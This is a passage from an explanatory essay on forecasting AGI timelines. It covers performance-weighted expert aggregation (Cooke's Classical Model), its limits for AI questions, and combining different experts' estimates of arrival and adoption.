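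Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned unequal weights more generally in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015) replied, in an article with the same title, that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. However, much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke, the model's inventor, and his co-authors. Because they have published their data, this is less worrying than a company head's claims about an unreleased AI model.

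The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. The results therefore support the method better than they support any particular set of weights.

To check whether differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

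Nobody seems to have published a forecast of AGI with weights from this model, though a panel such as LEAP could supply the test questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, and it would be more demanding for AI. The calibration score assumes that the test questions are independent, but results on AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the model could reject an expert for what is really one error counted many times. For a well-calibrated expert, the chance that ten answers all fall outside the expert's 90% ranges is one in ten billion if the questions are independent, but one in ten if the answers always move together.

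Adding questions from other subjects would not help much, because how well experts answer general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, doesn't predict how well they perform in their own field. Resources, a magazine on environmental economics and policy, points out that scientific panels can't collect years of answers from thousands of people the way forecasting tournaments can.

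AGI may not suit the model anyway. According to Colson and Cooke, the model's ideal subject is something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to people. Scientists know how such substances affect other organisms, but they have no comparably close substitute for AGI. Its date also depends on how much companies invest and what governments allow, and experts may have no special skill at predicting those decisions.

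### Different experts for different parts of the question

A forecaster can also ask each group only about what it knows, instead of giving it one overall weight. Karnofsky lists the expertise that different parts of his forecast need, including neuroscience for comparing AI models with brains, economics for judging whether growth could become explosive, and history for assessing past hype. He compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, when they understand only part of the problem.

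For AGI, company staff are the natural source on what models will be able to do in the next year. Superforecasters can better supply a starting point, such as how often technologies arrive on time or what the current trend implies. Economists know most about adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories became measurably more productive only two to four decades after they began using electricity. They add that software spreads much faster, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, though signing up is easier than reorganising a factory.

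The parts then have to fit together. For the chance that AGI is in wide use by 2040, the calculation is

P(wide use by 2040) = sum over years t of P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(adoption takes at most 2040 − t years)

The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that adoption takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Suppose AI researchers give a 30% chance that AGI arrives in 2030, a 20% chance that it arrives in 2037 and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2040. The chance of wide use by 2040 is then 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 20%, compared with a 50% chance that AGI exists by then.

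Splitting a question into steps can make the forecast too low if the forecaster treats related steps as independent. If five steps each have an 80% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives a 33% chance that all five succeed. But if success at one step makes the others more likely, the chance could be as high as 80%. Each group should therefore estimate its step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

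A larger difficulty is that no group specialises in the most important step, from next year's models to AGI. Karnofsky points out that no job or credential makes someone an expert on it. Company staff, laureates and surveyed researchers disagree about whether more computing power will be enough. Splitting the question stops disagreements about adoption from hiding this one, but the forecaster still has to estimate how likely it is that more computing power will be enough.

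Weights based on past accuracy face a similar objection, because only short-term questions can be scored and AGI may be decades away. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy over three years had almost no correlation with their views about 2100. Colson and Cooke accept that people will reject performance weights if they don't believe the test questions indicate skill at answering the real question. Sceptics and optimists disagree about whether test questions indicate skill at forecasting AGI.

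A poor score on short-term forecasts may be better evidence about an expert's AGI forecast than a good score. If half of next year's results fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, we have little reason to trust the same expert's narrow range for AGI, since distant events are seldom easier to predict than near ones. Questions with longer horizons would test every expert better. LEAP has already collected forecasts for 2030, but most company heads' predicted dates for AGI will have passed before all of those forecasts can be scored.
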